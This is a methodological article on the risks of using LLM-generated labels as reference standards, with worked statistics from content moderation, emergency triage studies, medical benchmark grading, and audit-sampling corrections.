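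In March 2026, Meta said that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The danger is that the same model, or a similar one, may both remove posts and label the sample used to measure prevalence. Suppose that 1,000 out of every million views go to violating posts and that an LLM detects the posts that account for 70 percent of those views. After the platform removes these posts, 300 violating views remain, all of posts that the LLM classifies as acceptable. If the LLM then labels a new sample, it will miss these violations again. Measured prevalence will be zero, although true prevalence has only fallen from 0.1 to 0.03 percent.

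In the next set of figures, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Meta credits the fall to LLMs that closed gaps in enforcement. The improvement may be real, but Meta doesn't say in the report's summary whether people or AI labeled the samples, so readers can't rule out that some of the fall came from a change in how prevalence was measured.

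Pinterest has published a more detailed method, which it uses every day to measure several kinds of violation. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it works:

1. The system samples posts from the day's views. Posts with more views, or with higher risk scores from Pinterest's enforcement models, are more likely to enter the sample.
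2. An LLM labels each post using a policy description that experts have reviewed.
3. The calculation gives each post less weight the more likely it was to enter the sample. If its risk score made a post ten times as likely to be chosen, it counts a tenth as much.
4. People label a random part of the sample as a check, and experts periodically update a gold set on which the team tests the LLM.

Sampling by risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times in three policy areas, which makes rare violations easier to measure. Every post keeps some chance of selection, so the sample can include violations the enforcement models missed. This avoids the selective checking that hid severe faults from the manufacturer. The enforcement models' scores influence which posts go to the LLM but never serve as labels.

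The LLM costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times faster. On the experts' gold sets, its F1 was within about 0.5 percent of that of Pinterest's human reviewers. But small errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. If θ is the true prevalence, r is the share of violations that the LLM recognizes, and f is the share of acceptable content that it wrongly flags, then:

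measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose that θ is 0.1 percent, r is 90 percent and f is only 0.1 percent. In a sample that represents a million views, the LLM would produce these labels:

| | Violating | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM says violating | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| LLM says acceptable | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The LLM is right 99.9 percent of the time, but measured prevalence is 0.19 percent, nearly twice the true figure. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, while still requiring the LLM to find enough violations. Pinterest can also correct the estimate using the error rates from its human checks, but it normally reports the uncorrected figure unless those rates become large.

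Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises as suspect until the team has relabeled the posts and sent the most influential ones to experts. This makes sense because false positives push the figure up. But a sudden fall deserves the same scrutiny, since a new kind of violation that the LLM doesn't recognize could replace one it does.

They also found that prevalence was only weakly related to confirmed user reports, and concluded that measuring prevalence reveals problems that reports miss. Users leave many violations unreported, and some look for prohibited content. But a measure with large errors could show the same weak relationship, so the human checks are much better evidence that the LLM's labels are sound.

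Pinterest has also extended these labels to experiments. In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) explain that labeling new samples for every experiment would be too slow and expensive, so they use a cheaper signal that the team has matched to high-quality labels, which can come from an LLM. An error in the LLM's labels could affect decisions about many product changes, even though no LLM labeled any posts from those experiments.

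### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language. Meta moved its own integrity reports to a six-month schedule to match.

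The Act itself gives no formula for the error rate and does not say who must supply the correct answers. The imaginary platform with a million posts could describe its performance in several ways, all from the same decisions:

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed, as a share of all posts | 1,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Wrong decisions, as a share of all posts | 4,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.4% |
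| Removals reversed on appeal | 200 / 10,000 | 2% |
| Removals that were wrong | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
| Violations left up | 3,000 / 12,000 | 25% |

A regulator that compared one platform's reversal rate with another's precision would learn little about which moderated better. The measures that Meta and Pinterest describe are not interchangeable either:

| | Meta's precision | Meta's prevalence | Pinterest's prevalence |
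|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Posts Meta acted against | Views | Views, with risky posts overrepresented and then reweighted |
| Who labels it | People | People, now with help from AI | An LLM, with people checking a random part |
| What it leaves out | Violations left up | Wrong removals | Wrong removals |
| Published figures | Global averages | Ranges by policy area | Relative results only |

Reporting by language could help test the Meta employees' claim that the models do worse outside English, at least for the EU's official languages. But each language needs its own sample. With 100 relabeled removals and a precision of 90 percent, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Each language also needs reviewers who can judge slang and irony without first seeing the model's answer. Meta plans to rely less on outside reviewers just as its models take on languages its earlier systems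 did not cover, and it may have few people who can check the results in those languages.

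## Clinical triage: reference standards and patient outcomes

Emergency departments triage patients, sorting them by how soon they need care. Hospitals usually find out what happened to a patient, whereas a platform seldom learns whether it was right to leave a post up. Later records could therefore help check a triage rating, but the check is imperfect because the rating affects the care a patient receives, and that care changes the outcome.

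### Triage scales and human error

More than 70 percent of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels:

| Level | Patients who |
|---|---|
| I | Need lifesaving treatment immediately |
| II | Are at high risk |
| III | Will probably need two or more kinds of resource, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous fluids |
| IV | Will probably need one |
| V | Will probably need none |

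A triage nurse usually chooses a patient's level from vital signs and judgment. The nurse has to decide who is at high risk and predict what doctors will order for everyone else, so competent nurses can choose different levels for the same patient.

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often nurses assign the wrong triage level, using records of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California. Five physicians and three nurses wrote rules for deciding from the records which level each patient should have had. For example, a level III rating was too low if the patient went on to need certain critical drugs or help with breathing, and too high if doctors used fewer than two kinds of resource.

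By these rules, 32.2 percent of the ratings were wrong. Most of the errors were overtriage (rating a patient as too urgent), and only 3.3 percent of all ratings were undertriage. But few patients are critically ill, so the overall undertriage rate can be low even when many of them are undertriaged. Nurses rated only 65.9 percent of the patients who needed critical treatment at level I or II. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients had an 18.5 percent higher risk of undertriage than white patients. A model that copied the nurses would score well against their ratings and repeat this disparity.

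The triage error rate depends heavily on how error is defined. Earlier studies of ESI put it between 12 and 45 percent. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, which covers 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, reports a rate of 66.8 percent, nearly all overtriage. Its reference standard was whether the patient ended up in a critical care unit. By that standard, rushing a patient whose suspected heart attack turned out to be minor would count as an error, even if it was the right decision for a nurse who knew only the symptoms.

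Experienced staff who rate the same written notes can agree much more closely. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), two senior nurses at a Hong Kong hospital reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.887. This version of kappa, the usual one in triage research, weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a two-level difference counts four times as much as a one-level difference.

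### Testing models against clinicians' ratings

One of the largest tests used the records of 39,375 emergency visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, where physicians do the triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared the ESI levels that seven models assigned from these records with those assigned by the 25 physicians who had seen the patients.

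| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as the physician | Average lean toward urgency, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 |

The choice of measure changes the ranking. Gemini tied with DeepSeek on kappa, although it matched the physicians' exact level much less often. GPT-5 Instant had the worst kappa but more exact matches than three of the other models.

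On average, each of the seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did. Nedos and colleagues call this overtriage, which assumes that the physicians were right. No second physician rated the same patients independently, so we can't tell from the results how much of the disagreement came from the models' errors and how much from the physicians' errors or reasonable differences of opinion. The physicians also saw the patients in person, while the models had only the age, the symptoms and any recorded vital signs. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the figures are of little use for judging what the best current models can do.

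*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used nurses' ratings as the gold standard but also checked some of them. The data were 1,057 recorded conversations between nurses and patients at three South Korean hospitals, which use a similar five-level scale. The sample included only levels 3 to 5, and the models had to separate level 3 ("urgent") from levels 4 and 5 ("not urgent").

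For the check, two emergency physicians rated 50 of the cases without seeing the nurses' or the models' answers, and a third settled any differences. The physicians agreed with the nurses on 46 cases (kappa 0.793). In the other four, the nurse rated the patient as less urgent than the physicians did.

An error rate of 8 percent looks small, but errors that all go in one direction can change which model wins. Nurses had rated 14 of the 50 patients "not urgent". Suppose all four errors were among those 14 and that the same share, 29 percent, holds for the 296 "not urgent" patients in the full data. About 85 of them would then really be urgent. If each model flagged those 85 as often as the other "not urgent" patients, the scores would change like this:

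| Model | Accuracy against nurses' ratings | Accuracy after correcting 85 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 76% |

Flash did best against the nurses partly because it seldom called a patient urgent when the nurse had not. Four errors are too few to show that Pro was better, since the true share of wrong "not urgent" ratings could be from about 8 to 58 percent, but they are enough to make Flash's narrow win meaningless. Lee and colleagues also looked for the models' weaknesses in cases where the three best models agreed with each other but not with the nurse, though the nurse may have been wrong in some of those cases.

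The source of the labels also matters in Lee, Shang and colleagues' *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026). With a basic prompt, GPT-4o reached a weighted kappa of 0.92 on practice cases from the ESI handbook, 0.60 on Korean records labeled later by expert consensus, and 0.56 on US records with nurses' original ratings. The handbook cases are also more complete, so the labels explain only part of the gap. Showing the model similar past cases raised its kappa on the US records to 0.65. The model may have learned the hospital's own conventions, which are often unwritten, or its nurses' habitual errors, and measuring agreement with the same nurses can't show which.

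Most tests give the model a completed record, which makes the task easier than real triage. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models for an ESI level at five points in each nurse-patient conversation. The best model reached a weighted kappa of 0.295, compared with 0.887 to 0.929 for three expert clinicians on the same conversations. The models did much better on completed records. They also agreed with one another more than with the reference labels, so a majority vote of models would have been a poor replacement for the clinicians.

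*Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLMs and nurses chose which kind of specialist a patient should see first. Two clinicians agreed on a list of acceptable specialties for each case, and any of them counted as correct. On 78 published cases, the models averaged 60 percent correct, and three nurses without special training in rare diseases averaged 49 percent. But the clinicians made their lists using information about the patient's actual disease, which neither the models nor the nurses had, so a sensible first choice based on the symptoms could count as wrong.

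### When the reference is what happened next

Wong and Wong scored DeepSeek-V3 against both expert labels and patient outcomes. For the labels, two senior nurses re-rated 236 emergency visits in Hong Kong without seeing the original ratings, and a third nurse settled disagreements. The model matched these labels 54 percent of the time on its own and 80 percent of the time when it was also given the relevant triage guidelines and similar past cases.

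They then looked at what happened to the 226 patients they could follow. A case counted as severe if the patient's life was in danger or the patient needed hospitalization or substantial acute treatment. On Hong Kong's five-category scale, patients in categories 4 and 5 can wait longest.

| | Original triage nurses | Model alone | Model with guidelines and past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases placed in categories 1–3 | 117 of 130 (90.0%) | 122 of 130 (93.8%) | 124 of 130 (95.4%) |
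| Mild cases placed in categories 4–5 | 78 of 96 (81%) | 66 of 96 (69%) | 77 of 96 (80%) |

The model alone disagreed with nearly half of the expert labels, yet it missed fewer severe cases than the original nurses did. This is partly because many of its errors, such as choosing category 2 instead of 3, don't affect the results in this table, and partly because it rated more patients as urgent, including many who weren't.

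Whether the nurses or the model alone did better depends on how bad each mistake is. Wong and Wong gave two penalty points for sending a moderately severe case to the slow queue and one for rushing a mild case. Sending a life-threatening case to the slow queue would have added five points, but this never happened. The nurses scored 44 points and the model 46, so the nurses did slightly better. If sending a moderately severe case to the slow queue had counted for three points instead of two, the nurses would have scored 57 and the model 54. An outcome can replace the expert's label, but someone still has to judge how bad each mistake is.

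In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) found that how well GPT-5-mini did compared with clinicians' Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels depended on the outcome used. The model read notes about two children at a time and chose the sicker one, for 114,052 pairs from two California hospitals. It agreed with the ESI levels 73 percent of the time. When one child was later admitted and the other went home, ESI had given the admitted child the more urgent level in 91 percent of pairs, and the model chose that child in 85 percent. But the model did at least as well as ESI at identifying which child would spend longer in intensive care or die within 30 days.

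Narang and colleagues point out that admission often reflects a hospital's own practices, which a general model has no information about. The results for death are based on only 217 pairs. The comparison also favored ESI, because the researchers paired only children with different levels. In a real waiting room, most children are at level III or IV, and ESI can't rank two children at the same level.

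The model also favored younger children. When it compared an infant with an adolescent, it was right 89 percent of the time if the infant was sicker, but only 52 percent if the adolescent was. Clinicians tend to overtriage younger children too. When the model and the clinician both wrongly put the infant first, the model's answer matches the ESI reference and is scored as correct, so its bias may be larger than measured.

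### How treatment changes the outcome

Treatment can make a correct rating look wrong. If an urgent rating gets a patient with a serious infection antibiotics quickly, the patient may never need intensive care. The rating then looks overcautious when judged by whether the patient needed intensive care or died, just as the manufacturer's repairs made its "high" ratings look mistaken.

Treatment can also make a poor rating look right. Suppose 100 patients have the same symptoms, and nurses rate half of them level III and half level IV for no good reason. The level III patients go to an area where tests are routine, so doctors use two or more kinds of resource on 40 of those 50. Doctors use two or more kinds on only 15 of the level IV patients and exactly one kind on the other 35.

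| | Rated III | Rated IV |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 |
| Two or more kinds of resource | 40 | 15 |
| Rating counts as correct | 40 | 35 |

The nurses appear to be right 75 percent of the time, even though their ratings contained no information about the patients. If doctors had ignored the ratings, the figure would have been 50 percent. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that, in their data, triage levels may have influenced how many resources doctors used. In the Hong Kong study, the people who classified the outcomes did not know the triage rating, but the doctors who decided on treatment and admission may have.

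Outcomes are therefore most useful when the triage rating had little chance to affect them. Admission is easy to record, but it depends on the hospital's admission practices and possibly on the rating itself. Death depends much less on judgment, but it is rare, and good treatment prevents some of the deaths that would have confirmed an urgent rating.

### How far model-made labels have spread in medicine

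The most established use is grading medical answers. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark from 2025, contains health conversations and criteria for judging responses. GPT-4.1 classifies each response as meeting or not meeting each criterion, and these classifications determine the tested model's score.

To check GPT-4.1, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 combinations of a response and a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of these. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *MeditronFO* (2026), which uses the same data, reports a score of 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. GPT-4.1 thus agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves.

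GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 appears to be below the ceiling set by the physicians' disagreement, although Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that it mostly reflects that ceiling. In their data, about 94 percent of the combinations had exactly two physicians, and 77 percent of all judgments were "met". A grader that matched the physicians whenever they agreed would therefore score roughly 0.80 to 0.86, depending on how it handled the split cases. GPT-4.1 must have contradicted physicians who agreed with each other, as a third physician sometimes would too.

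They also found that disagreement was about twice as common when a conversation lacked important information (28.0 percent) as when it contained no uncertainty (13.2 percent). The rate was only 13.4 percent when the medical evidence was uncertain. Adding the missing information might therefore reduce some of the disagreement without pressing anyone to change their mind.

Two graders can agree with physicians to a similar degree and still score the same model differently. Gemma-4-31B, with the settings the MeditronFO team used for grading, reached a macro F1 of 0.698, close to GPT-4.1's. But the team's score for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's own score on one part of HealthBench and higher on two others. The team therefore compares models only when the same grader scored them all.

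Newer benchmarks include more safeguards. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged 159 responses without seeing one another's answers or the automated grader's. The standard for accepting the grader was looser, because it could pass if its macro F1 at least matched the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, even if it did worse than two of them. It could also pass if its margin of error included their average, which is easier with fewer cases. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, addresses self-preference by using a second grader whenever the main grader and a tested model come from the same developer.

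In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) had 46 models mark whether each of 29 conditions was present in 380 hospital notes. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1, 0.725, and found 76 percent of the conditions that people had marked. A medical student or a first-year resident had labeled each note under a senior radiologist's supervision, so some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that such models could label notes, for example to select patients for research. A team that selected patients this way without further checks might miss about a quarter of those eligible.

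All of these are research uses. HealthBench and its successors score other models, not working nurses or doctors. The triage studies by Nedos, Wong, Narang and their colleagues all score models against clinicians or outcomes. They don't show whether any hospital or software vendor already treats a model's urgency ratings as the reference. Sax and colleagues do propose that hospitals measure the quality of nurses' triage with their automated rules, which involve no LLM. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the rules' results agreed with the rules on 96 percent of them.

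### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers dealt with incorporation bias long before LLMs. It occurs when the test under study (the index test) helps determine the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of testing whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so it will predict their decision better than it predicts the need for surgery. In the police studies that the paper reviews, a field sobriety test served as both the index test and the reference standard for impairment.

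A hospital would create the same bias if it showed nurses an LLM's urgency rating and then scored the LLM against the nurses' final ratings. Scoring it against admissions would create a similar bias if doctors considered its rating when deciding whom to admit. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* also describes diagnostic review bias, in which the person interpreting the reference test knows the index test's result. A positive index test may lead them to search harder for disease.

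The bias can also make an established test look more accurate than a better one. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* examines 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker used to detect serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the reference standard included the older test that procalcitonin was being compared with, such as C-reactive protein. This gave the older test an unfair advantage, as a hospital's existing LLM would have if its labels were used to evaluate a replacement. Only 2 of the 18 reports stated whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other.

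Leaving the index test out of the reference standard can also cause errors, because the test may contain information that no other source provides. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a plan for a trial of two kinds of scan, describes this trade-off. Showing the scans to the expert panel may lead the trial to overestimate their accuracy, but withholding them may cause the panel to misdiagnose some patients. The panel could record a judgment both before and after seeing the scans, but the researchers considered this impractical for a trial of that size.

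### Rechecking only the disagreements

Suppose a hospital compares its LLM's triage decisions with its nurses' and asks a senior physician to settle only the cases where they differ. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. It saves the physician's time, but it makes the LLM look better than it is.

In this example, the LLM and the nurses rate 1,000 patients as urgent or not, and the physician is always right. The last two columns show the patients' real condition.

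| LLM | Nurse | Patients | Physician rechecks? | Really urgent | Really not urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent | 180 | No | 140 | 40 |
| Urgent | Not urgent | 60 | Yes | 20 | 40 |
| Not urgent | Urgent | 60 | Yes | 20 | 40 |
| Not urgent | Not urgent | 700 | No | 20 | 680 |

The LLM and the nurses disagree on 120 patients, and the physician sides with the LLM on 60 of them. The hospital adds those 60 to the 880 patients on whom the LLM and the nurses agree, and counts the LLM as right on 940. But both are wrong on 60 of those 880 patients, and the physician never saw those errors.

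| | Compared with nurses | After rechecking disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity | 75.0% | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Specificity | 92.1% | 94.9% | 90.0% |

Rechecking only disagreements can change an apparent error into a correct answer, but never the reverse. Even a coin toss's accuracy would appear to rise from 50 to 56 percent, because it would agree with the nurses on about 500 patients and be right on about 60 of the disagreements. An imperfect reviewer can make the problem worse. If the hospital used a similar LLM instead of a physician, and it agreed with the first LLM on 100 of the 120 disagreements, measured accuracy would be 98 percent.

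GE's engineers did something similar. They reviewed only the repairs on which a classifier and the parts records differed, so their review could lower the classifier's apparent error rate but never raise it.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, reports that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also cites it as a source of bias. The method is still used. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers investigated 62 results that conflicted with the comparison tests. The panel's positive agreement then rose to 95.3 percent, although more than half of the conflicts remained unresolved.

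A simple remedy is to investigate disagreements without changing the original figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of an FDA-cleared test, reports the results of retesting samples with conflicting results but does not recalculate the panel's performance. Investigating disagreements is still worthwhile because it can reveal why a test fails.

To estimate the LLM's true accuracy, the hospital also has to recheck some agreements. If the physician reviewed a random 88 of the 880 agreements, about 6 would be shared errors. Multiplying by 10 gives an estimate of 60 shared errors. Adding the LLM's 60 errors among the disagreements gives 120 errors in total, which puts its accuracy at 88 percent.

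### What medicine asks of a reference standard

Medicine has no single rule for reference standards, but several checklists and guidelines address the problems described above. QUADAS, a checklist for judging the quality of diagnostic studies, lists incorporation bias as its own item. Reviewers now use a newer version, QUADAS-2. *Diagnostic Accuracy of MUM1 (IRF4) Immunohistochemistry in Chronic Endometritis* used it to rate three studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the reference standard might have included the index test or lacked independent confirmation.

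*How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* advises manufacturers to decide before a study how they will report, analyze and resolve conflicting results. This prevents them from choosing whichever method gives the best figures.

The FDA and the American Society for Microbiology, in its work with the CDC, both recommend reporting positive and negative agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity when there is no true gold standard. By this convention, the 90.9 percent "sensitivity" reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Korean study would be its positive percent agreement with triage nurses. Physicians checked 50 of the patients and found that the nurses had underrated the urgency of 4.

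## Audit samples and how to correct estimates made from model labels

A company can estimate how often its model is wrong by having people relabel an audit sample, a set of cases drawn with known probabilities from everything the model labeled. These people don't see the model's answers. The company can also use the audit to correct totals calculated from model labels, such as the number of severe faults in a year, but the correction doesn't show which unaudited labels are wrong.

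### How an audit works

Suppose the manufacturer has switched to a better LLM, which rates 1,200 of 10,000 fault reports "high". An audit has four steps:

1. The company lists all 10,000 reports, including those nobody has looked at since the LLM rated them.
2. A computer picks 500 of them at random.
3. Engineers rate the 500 reports without seeing the LLM's ratings.
4. The company compares the two sets of ratings and doesn't let the engineers change theirs afterward.

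Blind rating is easy to get wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks an LLM judge against human labels, reports that its labeling form showed people the judge's verdict and so pulled them toward it. Engineers could also guess the LLM's ratings if all the high-rated reports arrived in one batch, so the company should mix them with lower-rated ones. Keeping the engineers' original answers avoids discrepant analysis, in which rechecking only the disagreements makes a model look better than it is.

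If the engineers rated all 10,000 reports, and their ratings were correct, the results would be:

| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM rates "high" | 747 | 453 | 1,200 |
| LLM rates "low" | 187 | 8,613 | 8,800 |
| Total | 934 | 9,066 | 10,000 |

The LLM's sensitivity is 80 percent, its specificity is 95 percent, and it makes 640 errors. An audit of 500 reports would include about 32 of these errors, from which the company would estimate a total of 640, give or take about 215. The company would learn less about missed faults because only about 47 of the 500 reports would describe severe faults, so the margin of error on the LLM's sensitivity would be about 11 percentage points either way.

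If each rating takes five minutes, the audit takes about 42 hours. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many ratings.

### Why checking only suspicious cases fails

Random audits can seem wasteful because most of the labels people check are correct. Companies are therefore tempted to check only the cases that the model flagged, that someone disputed or that the model was unsure about. The manufacturer might get these results:

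| Reports checked | Errors found | Errors nobody sees |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 rated "high" | 453 | 187 |
| The 1,000 about which the LLM was least sure | 240 | 400 |
| The 50 that technicians disputed | 30 | 610 |

These checks are reasonable ways to find mistakes to fix, but none shows how many remain. The 1,000 least certain ratings have an error rate of 24 percent, far higher than the rate for the rest. If the company assumed the other 9,000 were correct, it would report an overall error rate of 2.4 percent instead of 6.4 percent.

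Checking only flagged items can miss many cases, as Sweden's hate crime statistics show. Police officers filed about 1.5 million reports in 2022 and flagged roughly 4,800 as possible hate crimes. Government experts read the flagged reports and confirmed 2,695. In *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025) estimated the number of hate crimes in all the reports. They trained a text classifier (a smaller language model, not an LLM) to estimate the probability that each report described a hate crime. They then drew 200 reports, favoring those with higher probabilities, read them, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Their estimate was 6,051 hate crimes, with a margin of about 1,100 either way, so the police had probably failed to flag between 2,260 and 4,452.

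The classifier's F1 was 0.96 on the flagged reports that experts had labeled, but an estimated 0.80 on all reports, so testing it only on flagged reports would also have overstated its performance. One of the researchers labeled the sampled reports, and the team acknowledges that these labels were less reliable than the government experts'. Even so, a few doubtful labels can't explain the gap between 2,695 and 6,051.

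### Finding rare errors

Waldetoft and colleagues would have had to read about 28,000 reports to get the same precision from a simple random sample. Sampling some cases more heavily than others takes much less work when the cases of interest are rare, as severe faults are. Stratified sampling does this by dividing the cases into groups (strata) and drawing a separate random sample from each. Bing's weekly relabeling likewise draws from different categories of search.

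The manufacturer could divide its reports by the LLM's rating and by how sure the LLM was. An audit of 500 reports would then give these results on average:

| Group | Reports | Audited | Reports each one represents | Severe faults found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "high" | 1,200 | 150 | 8 | 93.4 | 747 |
| Rated "low", LLM unsure | 800 | 100 | 8 | 13.4 | 107 |
| Rated "low", LLM sure | 8,000 | 250 | 32 | 2.5 | 80 |
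| Total | 10,000 | 500 | | 109.3 | 934 |

Without the weights, the company would conclude that 22 percent of faults are severe, when the true figure is 9.3 percent. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a simple random sample of 500. The margin on the LLM's sensitivity falls only from about 11 points to 10, because most of that uncertainty comes from the 8,000 reports in the last group. Each severe fault the audit finds in that group adds 32 to the estimated number of severe faults, and there is about an 8 percent chance that it finds none there.

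Errors may remain even if an audit finds none. Suppose engineers check 300 randomly chosen low-rated reports and find no severe faults. If a share m of all low-rated reports described severe faults, the chance of finding none would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when m is about 1 percent, so the company can be 95 percent confident that the share is no higher than that. By a shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit is about 3/n when an audit finds no errors in n random cases.

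If an audit of 300 low-rated reports finds no severe faults, as many as one percent of all 8,800 low-rated reports could still contain one. That would be 88 missed faults, so the audit can't show that the LLM detects more than about 89 percent of severe faults.

Waldetoft and colleagues had this problem with a second design. They read 100 reports that the classifier had labeled as hate crimes and 100 of the nearly 1.5 million others. The first sample contained 60 hate crimes and the second contained none. This gave an estimated total of 4,618, with a misleadingly small margin of error. By the rule of three, the nearly 1.5 million other reports could have included more than 40,000 hate crimes.

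### Correcting a total with the model's error rates

The LLM rates 12 percent of faults "high", but only 9.3 percent are severe. If the manufacturer knows how often the LLM makes each kind of mistake, it can work backward from the first figure to the second. Rogan and Gladen published the formula for this in 1978. It rearranges the equation for Pinterest's measured prevalence, with θ now standing for the true share of severe faults:

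θ = (share rated "high" + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the manufacturer, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges, along with a confidence interval and a way to divide the human labels that shortens the interval.

The denominator is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. When it is small, slight errors in the estimated error rates cause large errors in the result. Even in this example, if the company put specificity at 93 percent instead of 95, its estimate would fall from 9.3 to 6.8 percent. If it put specificity below 88 percent, the estimate would be negative. Three of the four corrected rates were negative in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where the specificity for one catalog was estimated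 from three human labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concluded that 48 audited cases for each of two versions of a system were too few to correct a comparison between them.

With 500 audited reports, the formula's margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. The company would get a smaller margin, 2.5 points, by ignoring the LLM and counting the severe faults in the audit. The formula does worse because it uses the audit only to find the error rates, not the share of severe faults.

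The formula's advantage is that the company can reuse the error rates. If the company knew those rates exactly, the margin of error would be only 0.8 percentage points. If the LLM rates 16 percent of faults "high" next month because more machines are failing, and its sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the company can calculate without a new audit that 14.7 percent of faults are severe. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the formula when the share of positive cases differed between the audit and the later data, and the formula's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The study's own method, which was more precise when nothing had changed, was off by as much as 14 points.

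Reuse is much riskier when error rates differ between the groups a company wants to compare. Suppose technicians at the South plant write more alarming reports, so the LLM overrates more of their minor faults:

| | North plant | South plant |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that are severe | 10% | 8% |
| LLM's sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| LLM's specificity | 95% | 91% |
| Faults the LLM rates "high" | 12.5% | 14.7% |
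| Estimate using 95% specificity for both | 10% | 12.9% |

The LLM's ratings already put the plants in the wrong order, and the correction widens the false gap from 2.2 to 2.9 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data from a comparison of two small models on exam questions. In biology, both judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's, and a comparison that used the same error rates for both models favored the wrong one with high confidence. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before assuming that they are the same. This requires some of the human labels that sharing error rates between models was meant to save.

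### Correcting a total with the audited differences

Prediction-powered inference, named in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses the audit more directly. The company takes the average of all the model's labels and adds the average difference between the human and model labels in the audit. With "high" counted as 1 and "low" as 0:

estimate = model's average + average of (human label − model label) in the audit

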